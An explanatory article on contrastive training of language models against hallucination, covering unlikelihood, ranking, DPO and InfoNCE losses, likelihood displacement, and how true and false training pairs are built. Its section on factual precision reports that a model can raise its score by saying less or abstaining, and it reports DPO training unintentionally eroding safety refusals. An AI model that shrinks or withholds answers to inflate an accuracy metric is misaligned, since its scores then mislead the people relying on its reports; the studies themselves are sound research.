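# Contrastive training of language models on factual and hallucinated text

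## What is contrastive training on true and false text?

Contrastive training adjusts a language model by showing it two texts, one true and one false, and rewarding it for distinguishing between them. Unlike ordinary training, which only gives the model text to imitate, it also gives the model text to avoid. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They write fluently whether or not the content is correct, and fluent output that is false or unsupported is usually called hallucination.

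*Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025), a thesis, describes a model that correctly named the Irish boy band Westlife's first album, *Westlife*, in one instance but answered "Coast to Coast" in another. As training material, these answers become "Westlife's first album was Westlife" and "Westlife's first album was Coast to Coast". The two texts form a contrastive pair, and the false one is its negative.

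The two sentences differ only in the album title, but rewarding the model for preferring the first may not teach it the fact. The model could earn the same reward by learning that debut albums are often named after the band, which requires no knowledge of Westlife. The central question about the method is whether training on many such pairs teaches the model to prefer true text in general, or only on the topics and kinds of error those pairs contain.

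### Probability and imitation

A language model has no separate store of true sentences. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a piece of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model completing "Westlife's first album was" gives the correct title a probability of 0.5 and the wrong title "Coast to Coast" a probability of 0.2. A program that samples its answers from these probabilities will output "Coast to Coast" about one time in five, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, some of them wrong.

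The probabilities come mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, developers use maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the model's weights to make existing text more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in the data aren't labelled true or false, and that the model is trained only on positive examples of fluent language. Training therefore raises the probability of a false sentence in the corpus just as it does a true one. Because the probabilities of all texts must sum to one, raising some lowers others, but nothing in the procedure directs that decrease towards plausible falsehoods rather than gibberish, as a contrastive pair does.

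### What counts as true

Hallucinations can contradict the user's input, the earlier context or well-established facts, according to Guo (2026) in *DHI*. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a co-author of the paper, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

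Factuality means that a text agrees with facts about the world. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of test questions, applies a strict standard under which a claim must be literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though astrologers would accept it. Faithfulness means that a text agrees with a source document supplied to the model. If a news article reports 200 job losses and the model's summary gives 2,000, the summary is unfaithful. A summary can be faithful without being factual if it repeats a number that the article misprinted. If it corrects the number without comment, it is factual but no longer faithful to the article.

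In practice, a person or program has to judge each claim, so "true" means that a checker accepted it. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia and stated explicitly that they measured support by a chosen source, not truth in general. Their annotators rejected the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities because Wikipedia did not mention it, though he may well have donated. They also rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia supports on the newspaper's page but not on his. When the researchers re-examined 30 rejected claims, they found that 10% were annotation errors like this. Anyone who builds contrastive pairs from such verdicts trains the model on the checker's mistakes too.

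### What the training may aim at

The training aims to make the model write fewer falsehoods. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) gives summarization as an example, with reference summaries as the true texts and hallucinated summaries as the negatives. It also describes MixCL, which trains conversational models by mixing true and false pieces of knowledge within a text.

A model can be good at recognizing false answers without being good at writing true ones. Lin and her co-authors trained a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to label answers to their questions true or false, and it agreed with human judges 90–96% of the time. They trained it on single labelled answers instead of pairs, but the material was the same kind of true and false text. The best GPT-3 set-up they tested for answering the same questions was truthful only 58% of the time. The model that labelled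 answers had an advantage in this comparison, because it had seen the questions and reference answers in training.

A third approach trains the model's internal representations, the vectors of numbers it computes between prompt and answer. A technique called activation steering shifts these vectors while the model runs. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built the effect of steering permanently into the weights. They trained only part of a single layer and reported about 30–40% less hallucination on several short question-answering tests. They describe hallucination as giving a confident wrong answer when the model should admit ignorance, so some of the reduction may come from the model declining to answer rather than answering correctly.

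### The argument from imitation

The older of two arguments for going beyond imitation comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. The questions were written so that some people would answer them falsely. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

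Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are probable under the training text because people often write them. A model that fits human text better should therefore produce more of them, which is what Lin and colleagues found. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model result was the 58% given above, while one human participant with internet access scored 94%.

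The researchers threw out some draft questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly, which partly explains that model's poor score. But larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, which the researchers had not used to filter questions. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests, so awkward phrasing is not a good explanation for the trend.

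They concluded that scale alone was less promising than fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of material) with objectives other than imitating web text. This supports contrastive training only loosely, because the remedies they had in mind included fine-tuning on examples of truthful answers, which is still imitation, though of better examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. Their results are also five years old, and most of the models they tested had no training beyond pretraining. Their general point seems to have been right. Kalai and colleagues note that later training stages have reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in model output, and they name direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, among the techniques that have reduced hallucinations.

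### The argument from classification

Models learn imitative falsehoods from false statements in their training corpus. Kalai and his co-authors showed that pretraining pushes a model towards errors even when the corpus contains no falsehoods. Their theorem appeared in the 2025 preprint and later in the peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues.

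Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it puts on E. Now set up a quiz. Toss a fair coin, and draw either a text from the true distribution behind the (error-free) training data or an error picked uniformly at random from E. The task is to say whether the text is valid. Any language model can take this quiz without further training, by the rule that a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Call the share of wrong verdicts err_IIV, for "Is-It-Valid". Then

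err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability of all texts above the threshold under the model and under the true distribution. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small.

The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. The model gives an error that passes as valid a probability above 1/|E|, but the error appears in the quiz with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the quiz error rate. A valid text that the model rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E| in the model. A calibrated model gives the texts at or below this threshold about the same total probability as the true distribution does. The valid texts among them have a combined model probability of at most |V|/|E|, since none exceeds 1/|E|, so the rest of the total must fall on errors.

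A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.005. A model that misjudges 30% of birthday items in the quiz must then write false birthdays at least 59% of the time, less δ. Under the theorem, the error rate also depends on how often facts recur in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts, which extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

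The theorem does not prove that a model which learns to tell valid from invalid text will stop hallucinating, because the inequality holds in only one direction. A model that gives the same wrong birthday 90% of the time, and splits the rest evenly between the right date and "I don't know", gets only about 0.14% of the quiz wrong, because it misjudges just one of the 364 errors. Its δ is zero. The quiz rarely includes that wrong date because its errors are drawn at random, whereas a contrastive pair could use that date deliberately. If anything, this is a reason to choose negatives with care, though the theorem is not about how well such training works.

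The bound also applies only to calibrated models, and any training after pretraining may break the calibration. Kalai and colleagues say that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore leaves open whether contrastive training will succeed.

Contrastive training is likely to help little with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. OpenAI gives the example of pet photographs labeled with each animal's birthday, where no algorithm will learn to predict the dates. Similarly, a thousand pairs of true and false statements about other people's birthdays contain no information about the next person's. Training on them could still make a model more likely to answer "I don't know" to new questions, or better at using facts already stored in its weights, as in the Westlife case.

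### Factual precision

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims. In 2023, Min and her co-authors found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both, so their metric, FActScore, scores claims instead of whole answers. It estimates factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct. FActScore splits the answer into short statements with one piece of information each, checks each statement against a knowledge source, and divides the number supported by the total. A model's score is its average over the prompts it answered. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies that year, and much lower on obscure people than on famous ones.

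The definition gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong birthplace counts as much as a wrong cause of death. It also doesn't account for what the answer leaves out. An answer with 14 correct claims out of 20 scores 70%. If it is cut to the ten claims most likely to be correct, and nine of them are, it scores 90% but gives the reader less information. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by saying less or by abstaining.

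Figures that OpenAI published in 2025 for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how large this effect can be. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. The share of correct answers among attempted questions rose from about 24% to about 46%, although the newer model got slightly fewer questions right. Factual precision could rise after contrastive training for the same reason, and finding out requires checking the number of claims or the rate of abstention.

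### Kinds of transfer

Transfer is improvement on material unlike the training pairs, and it can take several quite different forms. Suppose a developer trains a model on short answers about pop albums, and a program makes the negative examples by swapping one title for another.

- **New topics:** the model also makes fewer mistakes about rivers or drug doses.
- **New tasks:** it also writes more accurate biographies or summaries, not only short answers.
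- **New generators of errors:** it also copes with false titles that another model, or a person, made up.
- **New kinds of error:** it also avoids wrong dates, invented references or false claims about causes, where the training pairs contained only swapped names.
- **From synthetic to natural errors:** it also avoids the mistakes that models make unprompted, which nobody planted.

The last of these usually changes both the generator and the kind of error, so it is hard to tell which change caused a failure.

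Good performance on one kind of test is weak evidence of good performance on another. The true/false judge for TruthfulQA was trained only on answers from the GPT families, yet it was 90% accurate on answers from UnifiedQA, a model with a different design, and 89.5% accurate on the human participant's answers. These results show good transfer to new generators but provide no evidence about new topics, since the questions stayed the same. Lin and her co-authors expected some transfer from the benchmark to other tasks, but warned that a high score would not show that a model is truthful in a specialized field, in long texts or in an extended conversation.

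## How do the training objectives work?

Every method of contrastive training has a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a slight change in each of the model's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The formula for the loss and the pairs of texts that the developer supplies mostly determine which texts the model becomes more likely to produce.

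Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is". Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.3, Sydney 0.5 and all other answers together 0.2, and count each answer as one token to keep the sums short. Maximum-likelihood training on the true sentence uses the loss

−log p(Canberra) = −log 0.3 = 1.204

with natural logarithms, as in all the formulas below. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain of Canberra.

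A language model computes a raw score for every token, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A step of likelihood training pushes Canberra's score up with a strength of 0.7, which is 1 minus its probability of 0.3. It pushes every other score down with a strength equal to that token's probability, which is 0.5 for Sydney and 0.2 for the rest together. Sydney gets the hardest push down only because it has the highest probability among these other tokens. A correct answer in different words would get the same push if it had the same probability.

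### Unlikelihood: lowering marked tokens

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a term for tokens that the model should not produce. For one wrong token, the loss becomes

−α × log(1 − p(wrong token)) − log p(right token)

where α sets the weight of the new term. On Sydney the new term is −log(1 − 0.5) = 0.693, and it shrinks to zero as Sydney's probability does. The loss works at the level of single tokens, so someone has to mark which tokens are wrong.

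Welleck and colleagues wanted to reduce repetition rather than falsehood. When their likelihood-trained model always picked the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The tokens they treated as wrong were therefore words that had already appeared or, in a version applied to text the model had just written, words that completed a repeated phrase. To train on facts, a developer can instead treat the tokens of a false name or date as wrong. MixCL, the method for conversational models, applies its loss to spans of several tokens.

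With α = 1, the new term alone pushes Sydney's score down with a strength of 0.5, and pushes Canberra up by 0.3 and the other answers up by 0.2. The probability that Sydney loses goes to whatever the model already found likely, true or not. Adding the likelihood term brings the totals to +1 for Canberra, −1 for Sydney and zero for the rest. The rest come to zero only because Sydney started at a probability of 0.5. Welleck and colleagues showed that with α = 1, the loss raises all the tokens marked neither right nor wrong once the wrong token's probability is above 0.5. If Sydney had started at 0.6, training would also have made Melbourne more likely.

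*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the token-level loss for this side effect on irrelevant tokens. It adds that when a step has several wrong tokens, their influences interact, and the loss may fail to lower the probability of one of them.

### Ranking whole answers

People and programs can often tell which of two texts is better without knowing which token is at fault. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) began *BRIO* with the finding that likelihood training does little to teach a model to rank texts by quality. They had BART, a summarization model, write several summaries of each news article, then picked the best and the worst by ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only slightly more often than chance, in 54.8% of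 cases.

Their remedy was a margin ranking loss. A scorer orders the candidate summaries, and each pair of candidates contributes

max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + margin)

Here f is the log-probability of the whole summary divided by a power of its length. Without the division, long summaries would be at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers a text's probability. The margin grows with the distance between the two candidates in the ranking.

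In the Canberra example, with a margin of 0.1, the loss is −0.693 + 1.204 + 0.1 = 0.611. It pushes Canberra's probability up and Sydney's down until Canberra is about 1.11 times as probable as Sydney, when the loss reaches zero. Probabilities of 0.42 and 0.38 meet this condition, but so do 0.042 and 0.038, which leave a 92% probability for other answers.

Liu and colleagues report that a model trained on the ranking loss alone can rank another model's summaries but can't write its own. They therefore combined the ranking loss with the ordinary likelihood loss. On CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with highlights, the combination worked best when the ranking loss had 100 times the weight of the likelihood loss. The trained model ranked the better summary first 79.6% of the time.

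### Direct preference optimization

DPO also compares whole answers, but it measures each one against a copy of the model frozen before training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived it as a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a separate reward model on people's choices and then trains the language model to earn high reward without moving too far from its starting point.

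The derivation begins with an assumption about the choices. If answer w has reward r(w) and answer l has reward r(l), a rater prefers w with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The second ingredient is the model that would be best at the reinforcement learning task. Its probability for an answer y is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the frozen copy, Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the copy. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Since Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, it drops out of the difference between their rewards. The loss then needs no reward model:

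−log σ(β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)])

Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693, whatever the probabilities are. Suppose training with β = 1 moves the probability of Canberra to 0.6 and that of Sydney to 0.2, with the rest still at 0.2. Canberra's probability has doubled and Sydney's has fallen to 0.4 times its old value, so the ratio of Canberra's probability to Sydney's is five times what it was. The loss falls to −log(5/6) = 0.182.

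With β = 0.1, the same change would reduce the loss only to 0.616. To reach 0.182, the ratio of Canberra's probability to Sydney's would have to grow by a factor of 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. A small β therefore lets training move the model far from its starting point.

Each DPO training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one with equal strength. This strength decreases as the model gets better at ordering the pair. In the example, it falls from one half at the start to one sixth once the gain reaches five. It never reaches zero, as it can with the ranking loss. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

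### When the true answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss also falls, to 0.262, if the probability of Canberra drops from 0.3 to 0.2, Sydney drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and all other answers together rise from 0.2 to 0.7. The model now gives the right answer less often, but the loss falls because the ratio of Canberra's probability to Sydney's has grown by a factor of 3.3. Each column of the table below lists the probabilities of Canberra, Sydney and all other answers.

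| Loss | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 (start) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, on Canberra | 1.204 | 0.511 | 1.609 |
| Unlikelihood, on Sydney | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.105 |
| Ranking, margin 0.1 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.693 | 0.182 | 0.262 |

Only the likelihood loss gets worse in the last column. The unlikelihood term is lowest there, because Sydney is rarest there.

Preferred answers can lose probability during DPO training. Several groups had observed this before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and investigated its cause. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. For a question about Australia's capital, a shift towards "It's Canberra" would be harmless, but a shift towards Melbourne would not.

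For one-token answers, a DPO step pushes the score of the true answer, Canberra, up, pushes the score of the false answer, Sydney, down by the same amount, and does not push the other scores. If the model could set each score independently, Canberra's probability would always rise, so the formula alone does not force it down. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a similar condition for a single step, in which an answer gains probability if it wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies. Canberra meets this condition at the start, because it always wins and the model implies a win rate of one half. The paper also notes that in practice both the preferred and the rejected answer often lose probability.

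The tokens' scores are not independent. The model summarises the prompt in a hidden vector, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector, which is larger when the two align better. Training on the pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of Canberra's vector minus Sydney's. If those two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and a third token's vector may align with the remainder better than Canberra's does. Suppose a series of steps raises Canberra's score by 1.2, leaves Sydney's unchanged and raises the score of the other answers, treated as one token, by 2.86. Canberra's probability then falls to 0.2 despite its higher score, while Sydney's is 0.1 and that of the other answers is 0.7.

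Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training models on a single prompt per run, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Displacement occurred in every run, and it tended to be catastrophic when the preferred and rejected answers had nearly the same meaning.

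For longer answers, the CHES score measures similarity using the model's hidden vectors. It is the inner product of the preferred answer's summed vectors and the rejected answer's summed vectors, minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which counts how many characters or words separate two texts, did not predict the loss. A pair that differs only in an album title therefore may not cause displacement, even though its two texts look similar.

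The largest damage they reported was to refusals rather than facts. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the models had written. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the requests it had trained on, down from 74.4%, although the training aimed only at refusal.

Factual questions may also be vulnerable to displacement because they have few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which reviews the explanations for displacement, cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses are correct in these tasks. Probability that leaves the right answer is then likely to land on a wrong one. The same should hold for questions about capitals and birthdays, more than for requests that allow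 many good replies. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also measured displacement on test data, so the effect is not confined to the training pairs.

### Remedies for displacement

Several groups have tried to fix the problem shown in the table by adding the likelihood loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss. With equal weights, the combined loss in the Canberra example falls from 1.897 to 0.693 in the good outcome, but only to 1.871 in the bad one. If the likelihood term counts double, the bad outcome raises the loss from 3.101 to 3.481.

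Some evidence suggests that this works. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals. But refusals rose more when the researchers left the loss unchanged and trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, as measured by a length-corrected version of their score. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that an added likelihood term largely suppressed the decline of preferred answers, though it did not test whether these answers would have declined without the term.

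Keeping the preferred answer's likelihood from falling may reduce alignment performance. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested plain DPO, DPO with a likelihood term, and Cal-DPO, which adjusts the loss to keep that likelihood from falling. On two measures of alignment performance, both modified versions scored roughly half as high as plain DPO. The paper proposes its own method, so its versions of the competing methods may not have been the best possible, but the gap is large.

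In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) changed the part of DPO that ties the model to its frozen copy. The original derivation penalises movement away from the copy over all possible answers. They proved that the same loss follows from a penalty that covers only the answers in the training pairs. Under this narrower penalty, the best solution cuts both answers in a pair to at most 1/e, about 37%, of their old probability if some answer outside the pair has at least as high a reward as both. Canberra's probability would end at 0.11 or lower. If reward means truth, this condition fails for a question with one right word, but it nearly always holds for answers in full sentences because another wording is just as good.

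SquaredPO, a replacement for DPO, divides β for each answer by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its old one, so β grows when an answer loses probability. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred summaries still lost probability overall under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO.

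SquaredPO does not eliminate the fall in the Canberra example. With β = 1, the loss is 0.069 in the good outcome and 0.0006 in the bad one, so the bad outcome scores better, because the collapse in Sydney's probability counts five times. The protection SquaredPO does give probably comes from its loss flattening early, which reduces the gradient driving further change. Pipano and colleagues say they proved their condition necessary for resisting displacement but not sufficient.

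Reducing displacement also did not improve the summaries much. After four passes, GPT-4 as judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the untrained model's only 34.7% of the time, so long training had made them worse. It preferred the SquaredPO model's summaries 51.0% of the time, about the same as if there had been no training. After one pass, the two methods were close. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. None of these tests measured whether answers were true, so a remedy for displacement could still help factual training even if it does not improve general quality.

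### The credit problem

DPO gives every sentence in an answer the same weight, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens and the loss applies one weight to the whole sum. Suppose the preferred answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra. It lies between Sydney and Melbourne. Parliament moved there in 1901." The rejected answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney. It hosted the 2000 Olympic Games. Parliament moved there in 1927." The label is right, because two of the three claims in the preferred answer are correct and only one in the rejected answer is. But the preferred answer gets the year wrong, since parliament moved to Canberra in 1927. Training on this pair pushes up the probability of that false year and pushes down the probability of the true sentence about the Olympics in the rejected answer.

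Real training sets contain many pairs in which the preferred text is itself partly false. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sampled ten answers to each question and used an automatic checker, VeriScore, to estimate the factual precision of each. They used the pair with the largest difference in precision, if it exceeded 0.1. An answer with 70% of its claims correct can therefore be preferred over one with 55%, and the loss rewards the false 30% along with the rest.

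In a large enough set of pairs, some of the reward for false claims in preferred answers should cancel out. If a false date appears as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones, training raises and lowers its probability by about the same amount, while claims associated with higher precision become more likely. But this requires many pairs about the same fact. Chen and colleagues kept one pair per question, about 3,700 in all, so a mistake about an obscure person may appear in only one pair, with no other pair to offset its reward.

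The ranking loss has the same weakness because it also scores whole texts. The unlikelihood loss avoids it but requires someone to mark which tokens are wrong. Mask-DPO uses sentence masks to apply DPO only to selected sentences.

### Pulling vectors apart

The objectives so far act on the probabilities of texts. Representation contrast acts on the vectors that the model computes for them, and its usual loss, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. The loss sets a multiple-choice task: given an anchor, pick the one matching item, the positive, from a set in which all the others are negatives. In the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives as the widely used one, the loss is

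−log [exp(s(u, v⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(u, v)/τ)]

Here u is the anchor's vector, v⁺ is the positive's vector, and the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss.

In this example, the anchor is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the positive is "Australia's capital city is Canberra" and the only negative is "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The negative shares more words with the anchor than the positive does, so suppose its similarity to the anchor is 0.9 and the positive's is 0.8. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 1.313. If training changes the similarities to 0.5 for the negative and 0.9 for the positive, the loss drops to 0.018. Training raises the similarity between true texts and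 lowers the similarity between true and false ones. The loss does not use the probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, so the model could separate the two sentences perfectly and still answer "Sydney" half the time.

Developers combine the contrastive loss with likelihood training and hope that better vectors lead to better text. *CLIFF* applied contrastive learning to summarization in 2021, using reference summaries as positive examples and factually inconsistent summaries as negative ones. In *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text*, Hashem, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to describe houses for sale from a table-like record of their features. They added a cosine-similarity loss on the vectors in the part of the model that writes the text. On FactCC, an automatic check of faithfulness, the model scored 63.0 with this loss, while three earlier systems scored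 between 48.5 and 52.7. The gain was small on a second set of texts, based on Wikipedia, where the model scored 81.5 and one of the same earlier systems scored 79.9. Changing the vectors can therefore change what the model writes, but the size of the effect varies widely.

### What separates the two sides

None of these formulas contains a term for truth. If a developer swapped the labels in the Canberra example, each formula would train the model towards Sydney equally well. In DPO, the reward reflects whatever made the rater or checking program choose one answer over the other. Van den Oord and colleagues proved a comparable result for InfoNCE, showing that the optimal score for an item is proportional to the ratio of its probability as a positive to its probability as a negative. Even if all the positives are true and all the negatives false, this ratio could reflect truth or any other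 difference between the two sources of text.

In their own experiments with speech, the choice of negatives affected how much the model learned about speech sounds. A simple classifier using the model's learned vectors recognised these sounds with 64.6% accuracy when the negatives came from other recordings of the same speaker, and 57.3% when they came from a mixture of speakers. The model could probably tell many of the mixed negatives apart by voice, and so learned less about the sounds. A model trained on house descriptions can take a similar shortcut. Hashem and colleagues used advertisements for other houses as negatives, which a model can reject by noticing the wrong street or number of bedrooms. This teaches the model to describe the right house, but may not teach it to leave out invented features, such as a spa bath.

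Length is another such difference, since the more factually precise answer is often shorter. Chen and colleagues used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most about 10%, because otherwise the model learns from the length difference during DPO and ends up writing much shorter answers.

Two of the summarization experiments can be compared directly because they used the same ranking loss with different scorers. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) measured the faithfulness of the BRIO model with QAFactEval, a metric that generates questions about a summary and checks the article for the answers. On CNN/DailyMail, BRIO scored 65.9, while BART without the ranking loss scored 80.6. BRIO had learned to resemble the reference summaries, which scored only 48.6 because they were article highlights that often contained information missing from the article. A second metric, in which a language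 model rates consistency, showed a slight gain for BRIO, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues kept the formula but changed the scorer to rank each candidate by how much it agreed with the others. They reasoned that facts the model can infer from the article will appear in most candidates, while invented details will vary. The QAFactEval score rose to 75.5, still below that of BART without a ranking loss. Their reasoning depends on the model usually being right. For the Canberra prompt, the most frequent answer is Sydney, so this scorer would rank Sydney first and the loss would train the model to prefer it to Canberra.

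## Where do the true and false texts come from?

Developers make false texts by introducing errors into true ones, or they collect mistakes that a model has made on its own. With either method, the true and false texts in a pair usually differ in other ways besides accuracy.

Suppose the true summary of a newspaper article is "The factory in Leeds will cut 200 jobs in March." The table shows a negative made by each of the four main methods, and a cue that could reveal it as false.

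| Method | Negative | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a name or number | The factory in Bradford will cut 200 jobs in March. | A rare word, or one that fits badly |
| Retrieve another passage | Leeds lies on the River Aire. | An abrupt change of topic |
| Prompt a strong model to insert an error | The factory in Leeds will cut 200 jobs in March after unions rejected a pay freeze. | Extra length, or the second model's style |
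| Sample the model's own summaries and have a checker rank them | The factory in Leeds will close in March with the loss of 200 jobs. | Length, or anything else the checker's verdicts depend on |

Swapping takes little effort and hardly changes the length or style of a text, but the replacement word may not fit. A program that picks names at random may put the factory in Ulaanbaatar, and the model can reject that summary as odd without using the article. Even a plausible replacement can contradict the rest of the text, for instance if the program changes a person's year of birth but not their age.

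A retrieved passage is true and counts as a negative only because it doesn't fit the prompt. It can therefore teach a model to keep to its source, but not which statements are false. Hashem and colleagues used negatives of this kind when they took advertisements for other houses. A developer can make the change of topic less abrupt by retrieving a passage closer to the prompt, such as a report of job cuts at another factory in Leeds.

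### Errors written on request

To create *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write false versions of 30,000 true texts, split equally among answers to questions, dialogue replies and news summaries. They built the dataset to test whether models can recognize hallucinations, but its pairs of true and false texts are also in the form needed for contrastive training.

For questions, ChatGPT received some background knowledge, the question and the right answer, with instructions to write a plausible but wrong answer. The prompt described four kinds of error: contradicting the knowledge, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, and reasoning badly from the knowledge. In one example, the question is which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false one is U.S.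 Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question and then, given a second prompt, chose the more plausible one, which should leave a hard negative.

Highway 70 is a good negative because it has the same form as the right answer. Most of the other negatives differ in form from the right answer. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) reports that the true answers in HaluEval are mostly short names and the false ones mostly long sentences. Length in words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.970. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on these pairs could get most of its reward by preferring short answers.

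The prompt allowed the false answer to be only about five words longer than the right one, but five extra words more than triple the length of a two-word name. The problem was also easy to miss, because models that weren't trained on the pairs did poorly on the task. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether answers to the questions contained hallucinations, it was right only 62.59% of the time.

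To remove length as a cue, Volodichev and colleagues kept equal numbers of true and false answers at every length, which left only 1,108 of 10,000 answers. Other cues remained. On HaluBench, a larger collection that includes the HaluEval answers, a simple classifier given the words of an answer but not its source scored 0.842 before the balancing and 0.663 after.

Some prompted errors are easier to detect from their wording than others. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) scored answers by their word overlap with the reference answer, and reached 0.98 on HaluEval but 0.71 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions with errors written by GPT-4. This is weaker evidence than the length figure, because a model in training has no reference answer to compare with.

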